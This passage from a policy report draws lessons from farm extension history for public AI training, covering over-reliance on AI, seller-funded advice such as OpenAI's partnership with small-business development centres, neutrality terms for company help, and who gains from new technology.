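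Experience doesn't seem to fix over-reliance either. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that in a fact-based quiz, weekly AI users over-relied on it about 30% of the time, compared with about 27% for people who used it least. Like the seaweed farmers who never looked at pod size, regular users may not be recording what matters.

An evaluator needs to measure both how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI made doctors more accurate overall. When its advice came without a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong switched to correct advice 34% of the time, and doctors who had been right switched to wrong advice 8% of the time. With a citation, the figures were 77% and 65%, so acceptance of wrong advice rose more than acceptance of correct advice. A course that teaches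 people to "look for a source" could lead them to accept more wrong answers unless they also open the source and read it.

### Why literacy may lower enthusiasm

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, 2025) reports several studies in which people who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more willing to use AI, contrary to what public programmes tend to assume. Yet these people thought AI was less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did. The researchers attribute the greater willingness to AI seeming magical to people who do not know how it works, especially when it does something that seems human, such as writing a poem. For tasks that do not seem human, such as analysing test results, the relationship weakened or reversed.

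This measures willingness to use AI more than daily use, and workers who use AI most are often well informed about it. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that literacy redirects use towards checking and evaluation rather than reducing it. Both could be true if informed people drop the uses that impressed them and keep those that work.

A good lesson may persuade some people to stop using AI for a task. The TechAccess hubs' required measures don't record this, because they count people trained and organisations assisted. A hub could ask participants to name one job they had stopped giving to AI and explain why. "It got the dates wrong and checking took longer than doing it myself" is a good result, while "I don't trust it any more" probably means that the lesson went wrong.

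### Whether public training helps wrongdoers

Any course open to everyone will teach some people who mean harm. The extra harm depends on how much they learn that they could not easily find elsewhere. For an introductory course this is close to nothing, because anyone can already get basic instruction for free. The course might also reach thousands of potential victims for every fraudster, so the risk of teaching a few fraudsters is a poor reason to withhold basic training.

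The risk of misuse is a reason to be careful with advanced material. A lesson on voice fraud can play a sample call and teach people to hang up and ring back on a number they already have, without showing how to make such a call. A general course should not teach ways to get round a product's safeguards, and detailed training in attacking computer systems belongs with employers and colleges that know who their students are.

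Farming has a comparable case in ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bomb-makers have also used. The European Union bars the general public from buying its stronger forms but lets farmers buy them. Advisers still teach farmers how to use it, because the danger depends on who can get it.

Warning the victims has limits too. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) ran an eight-month randomised trial in which they sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,000 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for them than untrained ones. Britain has also given payment firms a financial reason to stop suspicious payments. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sender's and receiver's firms sharing the cost.

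### When rules and design do more than lessons

Indonesia banned some pesticides in 1986 and ended pesticide subsidies in 1989, before it had trained many farmers to spray less. Pesticide use on rice fell by more than half within a few years, when the field schools had barely begun, and harvests kept growing. But some incentives to buy pesticide remained. Waddington and White describe village cooperatives that still offered subsidised credit only to farmers who took a package containing pesticide, and some extension workers still earned commissions on pesticide sales. A farmer might therefore learn at a field school not to spray, but still have to buy pesticide to get a loan.

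A randomised trial in 180 Sri Lankan villages, published in 2017, found that giving households lockable containers for their pesticides did not reduce self-poisoning. Yet the country's suicide rate fell by about 70% in the two decades after the mid-1990s, as the government banned the most toxic pesticides one after another. Other things changed in those years, but the timing and the fall in pesticide deaths strongly suggest that the bans were responsible. Researchers found no sign that the bans had reduced harvests.

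In 2015 China's agriculture ministry also set a target of stopping growth in fertiliser and pesticide use by 2020. By 2019, fertiliser use had fallen by 10.3% and pesticide use by 19.5%, according to *Coordinative Management of Soil Resources and Agricultural Farmland Environment for Food Security*. Soil testing, training and new products all expanded in the same period, so the target alone does not explain the fall.

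Product design can do some of this teaching for AI, although the obvious remedies often fail. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites several studies in which the AI's explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. Showing people the AI's confidence in its answer has worked better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it helped people follow correct advice and resist wrong advice, whereas asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. Showing the AI's confidence works only if that confidence is reliable.

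The evidence on sources conflicts. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which sources discouraged people from accepting wrong answers, the reverse of what happened with the doctors. One possible reason is that people sometimes check a source and sometimes just take it as a sign of quality. A product team would have to test the effect of showing sources with its own users.

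Researchers in Lahore have moved from training doctors to changing the information doctors are shown. For *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues designed a trial that reminds doctors how accurate the AI generally is and colour-codes each case to show how far to trust the AI, according to the trial's entry on Clinical Trials Finder.

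The AI rule most like Vietnam's 40-day rule may be "Write down your own answer before you look at the AI's." In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did, though people liked them less. A teacher can give this rule to anyone in one sentence, and software can enforce it by hiding the AI's answer until the user has entered one. That makes sense for a benefits decision or a diagnosis, but it would be very annoying for a thank-you letter.

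Privacy depends even more on the product. In 2025 thousands of ChatGPT conversations, some with personal details, appeared in Google searches because users had ticked a box that made a shared conversation discoverable. OpenAI removed the option within days. Teaching hundreds of millions of people what the box meant would have taken far longer and worked less well.

A public training agency can choose which AI products to use in its courses and recommend to small firms. It can require that these products keep client data out of model training by default and flag uncertain answers. It should also ask what happens to learners when they return to work. Some large employers now count AI use in performance reviews, and others set deadlines that assume AI's speed and leave no time for checking. Like the Indonesian credit packages, these rules push people to use a tool whether or not they need it.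 Before training such a firm's staff to check AI output, the agency should ask their manager how much time they will have to do it.

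## Paying advisers without tying them to sellers

Waddington and White describe how village extension workers in India, like extension workers in Indonesia, earned commissions on pesticide sales by acting as go-betweens for pesticide companies. In China, the plant protection stations that were supposed to help farmers control pests began selling pesticide because they were short of operating funds.

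From the late 1980s the Chinese government cut extension budgets and encouraged local offices to earn the difference, often by selling seed, fertiliser and pesticide. Ruifa Hu and colleagues studied how agents used their time and reported in 2009 that these changes had reduced the time agents spent serving farmers. In 2006 the central government told local governments to separate selling from public advice.

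Low pay affects advice even when advisers earn no commission. In Zimbabwe and the Philippines, field school facilitators were paid so little that they did not spend enough time at the schools or visiting farms.

### How much sellers change what people do

None of these cases shows how much more farmers sprayed because of the sales. The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where David Wuepper, Nikolaus Roleff and Robert Finger (2021) surveyed 733 fruit growers facing an invasive fly. Some took advice from the public service and others from private advisers, who often worked for pesticide suppliers. Growers with public advisers were 9% to 10% more likely to use preventive measures, such as nets. Those with private advisers were 8% to 9% more likely to use synthetic insecticide. Growers who already preferred spraying may have chosen private advisers, but the gap remained after the economists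 adjusted for many differences between the farms.

Shopkeepers reach many more farmers than public agents do. In a 2003 Indian government survey, about 13% of farm households had got information from a dealer in farm supplies and about 6% from an extension worker. Pepijn Schreinemachers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 900 vegetable growers in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam and found that those who relied on pesticide shopkeepers for advice used considerably more pesticide.

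But dealers can also be effective advisers. Manzoor Dar and colleagues (2024) told seed dealers in some areas about Swarna-Sub1, a flood-tolerant rice, while farmers in other areas heard about it through the usual public channels. Adoption was over 50% higher where the dealers were told.

A dealer's reputation may explain the difference, because farmers can easily see whether rice has survived a flood but rarely find out that they did not need to spray. Suppose a dealer makes $3 on a bottle of pesticide and $30 a year from a regular customer. If there is a 5% chance that the customer will realise the bottle was unnecessary and go elsewhere, the dealer loses $1.50 on average by selling it, which is less than the $3 profit. If the chance is 50%, the average loss is $15, and the dealer does better by giving honest advice.

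Commissions can lead advisers to give very bad advice when customers cannot judge the product. For a 2017 study, Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent people posing as customers to Indian life insurance agents. In 60% to 80% of visits, the agents recommended a policy that was clearly worse for the customer but paid a high commission. When a new rule made agents disclose their commission on one product, they instead recommended another that paid even more and was not covered by the rule.

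### Why public advice is hard to run

Governments could instead pay advisers properly, but Anderson and Feder explain why governments have struggled to do so. Supervisors cannot watch advisers spread over hundreds of villages, and they cannot easily judge them by the harvest, which also depends on rain and prices. They therefore check what they can count, such as visits. Farmers know whether the advice was useful, but they usually have no say over an adviser's pay or posting.

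Extension funding is also hard to defend because the results are so hard to trace. When budgets shrink, governments tend to protect salaries and cut fuel, training and demonstration materials, so agents keep their jobs but can't get to the farms. Agents may also be the only officials in a rural area, so ministries give them other work, such as collecting statistics, distributing subsidised supplies, recovering loans, enforcing regulations and even campaigning at elections. This work leaves agents less time to give advice, so extension has even fewer results to justify its budget.

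Extension services are tempted to sell supplies because doing so eases several of these problems at once. The income pays for fuel, and managers can point to rising sales. An AI advice service that struggles to prove its worth could come to depend on a software company in much the same way.

### What governments have tried instead

#### Charging fees

A fee makes the adviser accountable to the person who gets the advice. In a Nicaraguan pilot in the 1990s, farmers paid part of the cost and the agents received bonuses from the payments. Gabriel Keynan, Manuel Olin and Ariel Dinar (1997) judged that farmers were willing to pay and that agents had become more responsive. They had no randomised comparison, and farmers unwilling to pay were unlikely to be in the programme.

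Fees work less well for small farms and for advice that mainly benefits other people. Pierre Labarthe and Catherine Laurent (2013) warned that privatising extension in Europe left small farms without adequate advice. They also found that private firms had little reason to pay for the trials and scientific monitoring that keep advice sound. In Kenya, farmers offered to pay less than half of what the Training and Visit system cost.

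#### Giving people vouchers

With a voucher, the government pays but the client chooses the adviser. The Netherlands tested this in 2004 by holding a lottery among small firms for vouchers worth up to €7,500 to spend on research by a university or institute. Maarten Cornet and colleagues compared winners with losers and found that, of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project that the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and one went unused.

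Britain had much less success with software. From January 2022 its Help to Grow: Digital scheme offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved software, and the government hoped to reach 100,000 firms. It closed the scheme after about a year because so few had used it. The Dutch firms had applied because they had a question for a researcher, whereas many of the British firms may not have known which software they needed, if any. A voucher for advice likewise doesn't help someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

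#### Contracting out

Governments can also hire private advisers. France randomly assigned some unemployed people to intensive help from the public employment service and others to similar help from private firms. Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand (2014) found that the public programme had about twice as much effect on finding work in the first six months. The firms received part of their fee for each person they enrolled and the rest if the person found a job. The economists think the firms made money by enrolling many people and doing little for each.

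#### Putting farmers in charge

Uganda tried to give farmers control through its National Agricultural Advisory Services (NAADS), which began in 2001. Farmer groups chose the crops or animals they wanted help with, and forums elected by farmers helped hire private advisers on short contracts. Farmers were expected to contribute only about 2% of the cost.

Samuel Benin and colleagues (2011) compared households in 2004 and 2007 and estimated a return of 8% to 49%. Farmers had chosen whether to join, so the enthusiasm of those who did may account for some of the gain. A later study by Ugandan economists was much less favourable. Farmers also had control only for as long as the government allowed it. Politicians changed the programme's purpose from advice to handing out free seed and animals, and in 2014 the president gave the army the job of distributing them.

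#### Paying for results

Rewarding advisers for results may make them more accountable, and small rewards did get peer teachers in Malawi to teach, but the effect depends on what the programme measures. American job-training centres in the 1980s and 1990s could earn bonuses if enough trainees found work soon after the course. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002) found that these short-term results were a poor guide to how much the training had raised people's earnings in the long run. Centres could earn bonuses by choosing trainees who would have found jobs anyway.

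Simple monitoring can help where the main problem is that advisers don't turn up. In Paraguay, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2021) studied a scheme that gave extension agents phones so that supervisors could track their location. The share of farmers visited by an agent in the past week rose by about 6 percentage points. Supervisors could not use the phones to judge the quality of the advice.

#### Separating advice from sales

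South Korea barred most doctors from selling medicine in 2000. Before the reform, doctors prescribed antibiotics to 81% of patients with viral illnesses, which antibiotics don't treat. Sylvia Park and colleagues (2005) found that this share fell to 73% afterward, while the share for bacterial illnesses hardly changed. Removing the profit reduced needless prescribing, but most of it continued.

France applied the same idea to pesticides in 2021, when it made companies choose between selling them and advising on them. Most distributors chose to sell, and few farmers went to independent advisers. Members of parliament who reviewed the reform in 2023 considered it a failure, and in 2025 France relaxed the rule for distributors. Banning sellers from advising does little good unless someone else is ready to advise farmers.

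Public advisers can compete with sellers by using the sellers' methods. In a 1983 trial with 435 American doctors, Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai sent pharmacists on short visits to some of the doctors, as drug companies send sales representatives. The pharmacists explained why three overused types of drug were often a poor choice. The doctors they visited prescribed 14% less of these drugs than the comparison group, and the researchers estimated that the visits saved more than they cost.

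### Companies that pay for AI training

AI companies already pay for much of the advice that small American firms get about AI. In 2025, OpenAI ran workshops in five cities, where its staff and volunteers worked directly with business owners (OpenAI's *Small Business Jam Report*, 2025). More than 200 firms registered in Miami. Consultants from the local Small Business Development Center (SBDC), part of a publicly supported advice network, helped run that workshop (FIU Business' *FIU helps power OpenAI Academy’s effort to bring AI skills*).

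In July 2026 the company expanded this into a national programme (OpenAI, *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program*, 2026). Its workshops teach owners to use one product. TechInformed's *OpenAI adds hands-on AI support for small businesses* reports that participants in a Californian workshop were to learn when to use ChatGPT's search, data analysis, voice and project features. The California governor's business office and the Silicon Valley SBDC co-presented a similar event in San Jose (OpenAI Academy, *ChatGPT for small businesses*, 2026). When public bodies co-present a product course, owners could easily mistake it for neutral advice.

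The largest agreement so far came on September 30, when America's SBDC (2026), the association that represents the centres, announced a national partnership with OpenAI. The company's own announcement, OpenAI's *Helping small businesses put AI to work*, argues that small teams have little time to work out where to start and that a trusted adviser makes it easier. Mchunu (2026), in *America's SBDC and OpenAI Bet on Local Advisors*, sets out the partners' terms:

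- OpenAI will train about 150 SBDC advisers.
- The advisers will run in-person workshops for at least 1,000 small firms and follow up with the owners afterwards.
- Advisers and clients who complete a workshop will get free access to ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month.
- The partners plan to write guides together for the rest of the network, on subjects such as marketing, manufacturing and government contracting.

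In November OpenAI also began to recruit its own advisers, local experts whom it will fund to help small firms with projects the owners choose (OpenAI's *OpenWorks*). The experts receive up to $8,000 a month and must give four full days of free in-person help a month, among other duties (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Launches OpenWorks, Paying Local AI Experts Up to $8,000 a Month*). The firms get three free months of ChatGPT Business. A TechAccess hub that spent its whole $1 million annual grant at that rate could pay only about ten experts, and it may have to compete with OpenAI to hire them.

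Google's philanthropic arm also supports free courses that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) hopes will reach 40,000 small firms. The federal Small Business Administration, which helps to fund the SBDCs, is offering up to 100,000 firms $250 each in computing credits through a $25 million programme with the AI company Perplexity (GovCIO Media & Research's *SBA Sees AI as the ‘Great Equalizer’ for Small Businesses*). The credits alone would use up the full $25 million. Like the American machines in Italy, they may not achieve much without training.

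### The case for and against the SBDC pilot

The pilot's main advantage is speed. OpenAI can start training advisers within months, while NSF does not appear to have chosen any TechAccess hubs yet. OpenAI also knows its own product better than any public trainer could, and it can update the lessons as soon as the product changes. The design is sensible too, because owners practise on their own tasks with a local adviser who follows up later, and the stated aims include responsible use and judging whether the tool helps the business.

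The training costs the public little but is not free. If each of the 150 advisers, whom taxpayers help to pay, spends five days on training, workshops and follow-up, that is 750 days they could have spent on other work.

The main argument against it is that an adviser who has practised only with ChatGPT can't say from experience whether a rival would be cheaper or safer for client files. Nobody has reported that the advisers will earn commissions, and most of them probably want to do right by their clients, but honesty doesn't remove a bias that comes from what they know. OpenAI also has little reason to advise a firm against using AI. As with unneeded spraying, the owner may never find out that the AI wasn't needed, so the company's reputation doesn't give it much reason to be careful.

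The free subscriptions add to this problem. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues found that American doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug company, typically worth less than $20, prescribed the drug it was promoting more often than doctors who had accepted none. Doctors who already liked the drug may have been more willing to accept the meal, so the study does not prove that the meals changed what doctors prescribed. Gifts to learners can also distort attendance. Waddington and White report that some Zimbabwean farmers joined field schools because they were promised seed loans, and left when the loans stopped. Similarly, if people came to a workshop to get free ChatGPT Plus, high attendance would make it look successful until the free access ended.

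The pilot covers only 1,000 firms, while the network serves roughly one million entrepreneurs each year. The jointly written guides matter more, because advisers across the country could use them long after the pilot ends.

America's SBDC has not tied itself to one company. Mchunu notes that it has trained more than 500 advisers through its own AI certificate and recently ran an AI competition with Google. The American Federation of Teachers similarly took a combined $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to set up an academy for AI teaching. Having several sponsors makes it easier to refuse any one of them, but they all benefit if people use more AI, so having more sponsors doesn't help clients who shouldn't use AI at all.

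Maryland has a publicly funded alternative. The University of Maryland's business school wrote its own course, taught it to more than 50 small firms in one county, and won $1 million in federal money to offer it statewide with the Maryland SBDC (BriefGlance's *UMD's $1M Grant Aims to Give Maryland Small Businesses an AI Edge*). It would be inexpensive and informative to compare its clients with those of the OpenAI pilot a year later, particularly on how many had been advised against a tool.

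### Existing rules on neutrality

According to the Small Business Administration's standard client form, SBDC counsellors have already agreed not to recommend goods or services from sources in which they have an interest, and not to accept fees or commissions arising from their advice. It is unclear whether a free subscription counts as an interest, but the agency could clarify this in one sentence.

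General federal rules cover organisations that spend grant money, including most future TechAccess hubs. These organisations must normally buy through open competition, may not insist on a brand when an equal product would do, and must forbid staff to accept gifts from contractors. Because the rules are mainly about purchases, most would not apply when a company gives a hub free software and free trainers.

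Participants in SeedAI's workshop wanted to close this gap, although some worked for technology companies. They described companies that had offered institutions equipment or tools only if the institutions agreed not to work with competitors. They also warned that skills learned on one product may not transfer to another, and that the product may not exist in two years. Their report recommends that NSF write guidance on exclusivity and on keeping programmes independent of any one platform. NSF does not have to follow this recommendation, but it has time to put such terms into the first TechAccess awards.

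### Terms for accepting a company's help

Disclosure is the easiest term to obtain, but it is too weak to rely on alone. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A public body should therefore ask for all of the following:

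- Before the session, learners hear who paid for it and what the adviser and the adviser's organisation received, including free software.
- The adviser shows every task on products from at least two competing companies, and also shows how to do it without AI.
- The public body writes or approves the content, and may include the product's failures and the cases where people should not use it. The company may correct factual errors but has no veto.
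- The public body owns the materials and can keep using and changing them after the partnership ends.
- Nobody receives money, bonuses or renewed funding according to how many people sign up, how much they use the product or how many keep paying for it.
- The company may not restrict the public body's work with competitors.
- Any free subscription has a stated end date, does not turn into a paid one automatically, and lets users take their files with them. Advisers get the same access to competing products, paid for by the public body if necessary.
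- Advisers record how often they recommend a cheaper product or no AI at all, and the public body publishes the totals for each sponsored programme beside those for programmes without a sponsor.

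## Reaching the people programmes tend to miss

Even advisers with nothing to sell help only the people who come to them, who are seldom the people with the least. A programme can widen inequality through unequal access, when better-off people get more of the advice, or through unequal gains, when everyone gets the same advice but better-off people profit more from it. Better recruitment can fix unequal access, but it doesn't help people who would lose money by following the advice.

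### Who joined farmer field schools

Waddington and White report that two-thirds of field school projects aimed to empower farmers, so one might expect them to have reached the poorest. *Why targeting matters* (Phillips, Waddington and White, 2015) compared the farmers who attended with their neighbours and with farmers in places that had no school.

| | Farmers at field schools | Their neighbours | Farmers in places without a school |
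|---|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Women | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| Farm size (hectares) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Members of a farm association | 41% | 13% | no data |

The biggest gap, in association membership, comes from a single study. The schooling figures rest on 14 to 24 studies each, though not the same ones in every column. Taken at face value, about 0.7 of the 1.1 years' difference in schooling was between places, and only 0.4 came from who joined within a village. The choice of villages may therefore have mattered more than the choice of people. Those who joined had no more land than their neighbours, so the schools did not simply serve the rich, but they did have a bit more schooling and probably better connections.

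Some of this exclusion was deliberate. About a fifth of the programmes looked for educated farmers and a quarter for members of existing groups, because organisers expected them to learn faster and teach others. Only 9% of programmes were open to everyone.

The rest came from how organisers filled places. An organiser who needs 25 names and knows nobody in the village asks its leader or calls a meeting. The leader suggests people he knows, and people at a meeting can suggest only those they think of. In one Kenyan programme, no household headed by a woman was represented at the meeting to choose participants. A Ugandan programme was meant to be open to all, but community leaders helped with recruitment, and most places went to their contacts or to members of existing groups. In Cambodia, the organisers asked for literate farmers of good standing and let a charity choose them with the village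 leader, who passed over poorer farmers.

Villagers sometimes choose participants well. Phillips and colleagues cite research in which communities identified their neediest members well, which makes sense because neighbours know who is poor. Problems arise when a place on the course is worth having and nobody checks who got it.

Other people could not have attended even if chosen. Women in Liberia had children to look after, and some there and in Zimbabwe could not get their husbands' permission. A Kenyan programme asked for a small payment that poorer farmers could not afford. In an Ecuadorean programme, about half the original members dropped out.

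### Segregated extension in the United States

In the American South, officials excluded Black farmers on purpose. The Smith-Lever Act sent extension money through the white agricultural colleges. *Black Farmers and the Agricultural Cooperative Extension Service* (Whayne, 1998) describes the Act's effect in Alabama. The Tuskegee Institute, a Black college, had run an ambitious programme for Black farmers that white officials did not control, but after the Act it depended on the state's white college. Of $10,000 in Smith-Lever money, the state gave Black colleges $1,800. Black agents tended to start with better training than white agents but earned far less.

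Doxey Wilkerson of Howard University measured the result across 16 southern states for the presidents of the Black land-grant colleges. *Agricultural Extension Services Among Negroes in the South* (Wilkerson, 1942) reported that Black people made up 24% of the rural population but only 549 of the 4,149 extension agents (13%). Work with Black families received 5.5% to 6.7% of extension funding each year. The average Black farm agent had 2,781 Black farmers to serve, while the average white agent had 1,303 white farmers. Of the 291 counties with at least 1,000 Black-run farms, a quarter had no Black farm agent and no Black home agent (home agents advised on running the household).

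A year earlier, a committee of white extension directors had defended the system with arguments that still turn up in milder forms. The directors said that white agents also served Black families. Wilkerson had interviewers ask Black agents in 18 counties, who estimated that agents of each race typically spent about 2% of their time on families of the other race. The sample was small and relied only on Black agents' estimates, but the directors had published no data.

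The directors also judged fairness by how much land Black farmers worked instead of how many Black people lived in the countryside. By that measure, people with the least land deserved the least help. An AI programme should compare its learners with everyone who lives in the area, because comparing them with current AI users or registered businesses would repeat the mistake.

Their remaining argument was that Black tenants would benefit most if white agents advised their landlords. But landlords and tenants wanted different things. Whayne describes how the Extension Service introduced planters to tractors and seasonal labour, which let them do without tenants. Alabama lost 90% of its Black farm population between 1930 and 1970. City jobs and farm machinery would have taken many people off the land anyway, but advising landlords was clearly no substitute for advising tenants directly.

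Until July 1965, Black and white agents worked in separate buildings in 33 of the 35 Alabama counties that had Black agents. Funding stayed unequal for longer. According to The Century Foundation, an American think tank, Black land-grant colleges had no federal extension money of their own until 1972. Congress later set their minimum share at 20% of Smith-Lever funds, but between 2008 and 2022 it provided about $700 million instead of the $897 million implied by that minimum.

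A state AI hub could unintentionally repeat some of this by sending all its training money through the state's largest university. Writing the share for Black and tribal colleges into the original agreement would be safer than leaving it to that university's discretion.

### Women farmers and women advisers

In 1988 and 1989 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed extension services around the world and found that women received about 5% of the services' resources and held 15% of their posts. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey on that scale. Women make up about 43% of the farm labour force in developing countries.

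When women farmers adopt new methods less than men do, it is mostly because they have fewer resources. Cheryl Doss and Michael Morris (2001) studied improved maize in Ghana and found that women were no less likely to adopt it than men with similar land, labour, schooling and contact with extension agents. Women had less of all these, so advice alone would not have closed the gap. In Ethiopia, Niklas Buehren and colleagues found that a project to strengthen extension helped households headed by men and by women about equally, so the gap between them did not change.

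The evidence on hiring women as advisers is mixed. Farmers in Malawi rated women teachers as less able, but women in Mozambique adopted more when the contact farmer was a woman. It may matter more whom the adviser speaks to. In the Ugandan trial of maize videos, Lecoutere, Spielman and Van Campenhout also varied who in the household watched. Showing the video to the wife increased her knowledge and her say in farm decisions, while using a female presenter had less consistent effects.

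### How a useful technique can make farmers poorer

Equal access would not be enough if the technique itself leaves latecomers worse off. Willard Cochrane, an economist at the University of Minnesota, explained in 1958 how this happens and called it the treadmill.

Suppose 100 farms each spend $3,000 to grow 1,000 bushels of maize and sell them for $4 each, for a profit of $1,000. A new seed raises each farm's harvest by 10% and its costs by $100. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the price has to fall by 2% for buyers to take 1% more.

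| Farms using the new seed | Price per bushel | Profit with the new seed | Profit with the old seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | | $1,000 |
| 10 | $3.92 | $1,212 | $920 |
| 50 | $3.60 | $860 | $600 |
| 100 | $3.20 | $420 | |

At every stage a farmer does better by switching, but once everyone has switched, each farm earns less than half of what it did before. Buyers get nearly all the benefit, since they save $80,000 on the original harvest and also get more maize. The farms together lose $58,000. The last farms to switch have the lowest incomes during the change, and some have to sell up.

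An adviser who trains the first ten farms raises their combined profits by $2,120 but lowers those of the other ninety by $7,200. An evaluation comparing the two groups would show a gain of $292 per trained farm, although $80 of that is the average loss per untrained farm.

The treadmill effect does not always occur. If the district is small and sells on a world market, the price stays at $4, so adopters earn $1,300 and the others still earn $1,000. Farmers who eat most of what they grow also keep the gain.

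### The Green Revolution

The largest test of Cochrane's argument began in the 1960s, when high-yielding wheat and rice spread through much of Asia and Latin America. Critics such as Francine Frankel and Keith Griffin argued in the 1970s that large farmers gained most because they had irrigation, credit and officials' attention. In 1995 Donald Freebairn reviewed more than 300 studies and found that about 80% of those that reached a conclusion on inequality reported that it had grown. Studies by Western authors comparing several countries were more likely to find this than studies by Asian authors of places in India or the Philippines. Waddington and White add that many of the techniques did not suit small African farms, especially women's farms.

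Researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute followed households in southern India from 1973 to 1994. Small farmers' real incomes rose by about 90%, and those of landless labourers, who were poorer still, rose by about 125%. Bigger harvests created more paid work. Other parts of India's economy also grew over those two decades, so the new seeds account for only part of the gains.

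The best argument for the Green Revolution is that it made food cheaper, because the poorest households spend much of their income on food and many grow little or none. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin (2003) estimated that food prices in 2000 would have been at least a third higher without the new crop varieties. Jan von der Goltz and colleagues (2020) matched the spread of these varieties to records of about 600,000 births and concluded that the varieties had cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points.

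Evenson and Gollin also found that farmers gained only where their costs fell more than prices. Farmers on dry land, where the new seeds did badly, got lower prices without bigger harvests. So the critics and defenders can both be right, since the critics mostly looked at people who sold food and the defenders wrote a good deal about people who bought it.

The same question applies to AI. If AI makes bookkeeping, translation or legal letters cheaper, poor customers gain, but bookkeepers and translators may lose. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs on a large online marketplace after its release and earned about 5% less a month. Highly rated freelancers fared no better. An AI course is still worth having for people who sell these services, just as the hundredth farm does better with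 the new seed than without it, but the organiser should not promise them higher incomes.

### Who uses AI

Gaps in AI use are closing in some respects but not in others. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in a 2025 study with OpenAI, sorted ChatGPT's users by first name and found that the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. But Nicholas Otis and colleagues pooled 18 surveys and other studies covering more than 140,000 people, and found that women used generative AI less than men in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. A gap remained even where everyone had the same opportunity to use it. Many of these studies predate the 2025 figures, so they probably overstate today's gap.

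The gap by education is much larger. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults with no more than a high school diploma had ever used ChatGPT, compared with about half of those with a university degree. Among teenagers, use also differs by income. Pew reported in December 2025 that 62% of teenagers in households earning at least $75,000 used ChatGPT, compared with 52% in poorer households. Poorer teenagers were twice as likely to use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters (14% against 7%). Asking teenagers only whether they used "AI" would not have revealed that difference.

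Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the rest of the world. The gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Both findings can be true, because a country that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its use but may still have fallen further behind. Even within the European Union, use in 2025 ranged from about 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark, according to Eurostat.

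All these figures will have risen since, so a hub should run its own short survey before deciding whom to look for. If American patterns still hold, a person's schooling is a better guide to who is missing than their sex.

### Why AI advice helped some firms and hurt others

People with access to AI do not always benefit from it. In the Kenyan trial, the GPT-4 adviser hurt business owners who had been struggling, while those who had been doing well may have benefited. The estimates for the two groups are imprecise because each uses only part of the sample.

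Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, first thought that struggling owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, does not support this. Struggling and more successful owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they carried out.

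Most other early studies found that AI helped weaker workers most. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled gained about twice as much, and the best gained very little. When Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave some professionals ChatGPT for short writing tasks, the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the Boston Consulting Group consultants with below-average scores improved by 43%, and those with above-average scores by 17%.

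One likely explanation is that AI did different things in these studies. In customer support and short writing tasks, it produced something close to the finished work, which helps the weakest people most. If the AI's draft deserves 70 marks out of 100, someone who would have scored 50 alone gains 20 by handing it in, while someone who would have scored 65 gains 5.

The Kenyan owners got ideas instead, which they had to choose between and then carry out. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard, where one of the economists works, asks what happens when AI offers five ideas and the user picks the wrong one. Suppose a good idea adds $50 a month to profit and a bad one costs $40. If p is the chance that the owner picks a good one, the expected gain is

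50p − 40(1 − p)

An owner who picks well 70% of the time gains $23 a month on average, and one who picks well 30% of the time loses $13. An owner who picks well less than about 44% of the time would be better off without the adviser. Everyone gets the same list of ideas, so the benefit depends on judgement that successful owners already have.

The speed of feedback may matter as well. A support agent who sends a bad reply hears about it within minutes, but a shopkeeper who cuts prices on a chatbot's advice may need months to see that profits have fallen, and may then blame something else.

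Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests giving weaker firms help with finished pieces of work before general business advice. When they want advice, a human adviser could help them choose one idea and try it cheaply, for example by changing the price of one product for two weeks and recording sales.

### Training the most able or the excluded

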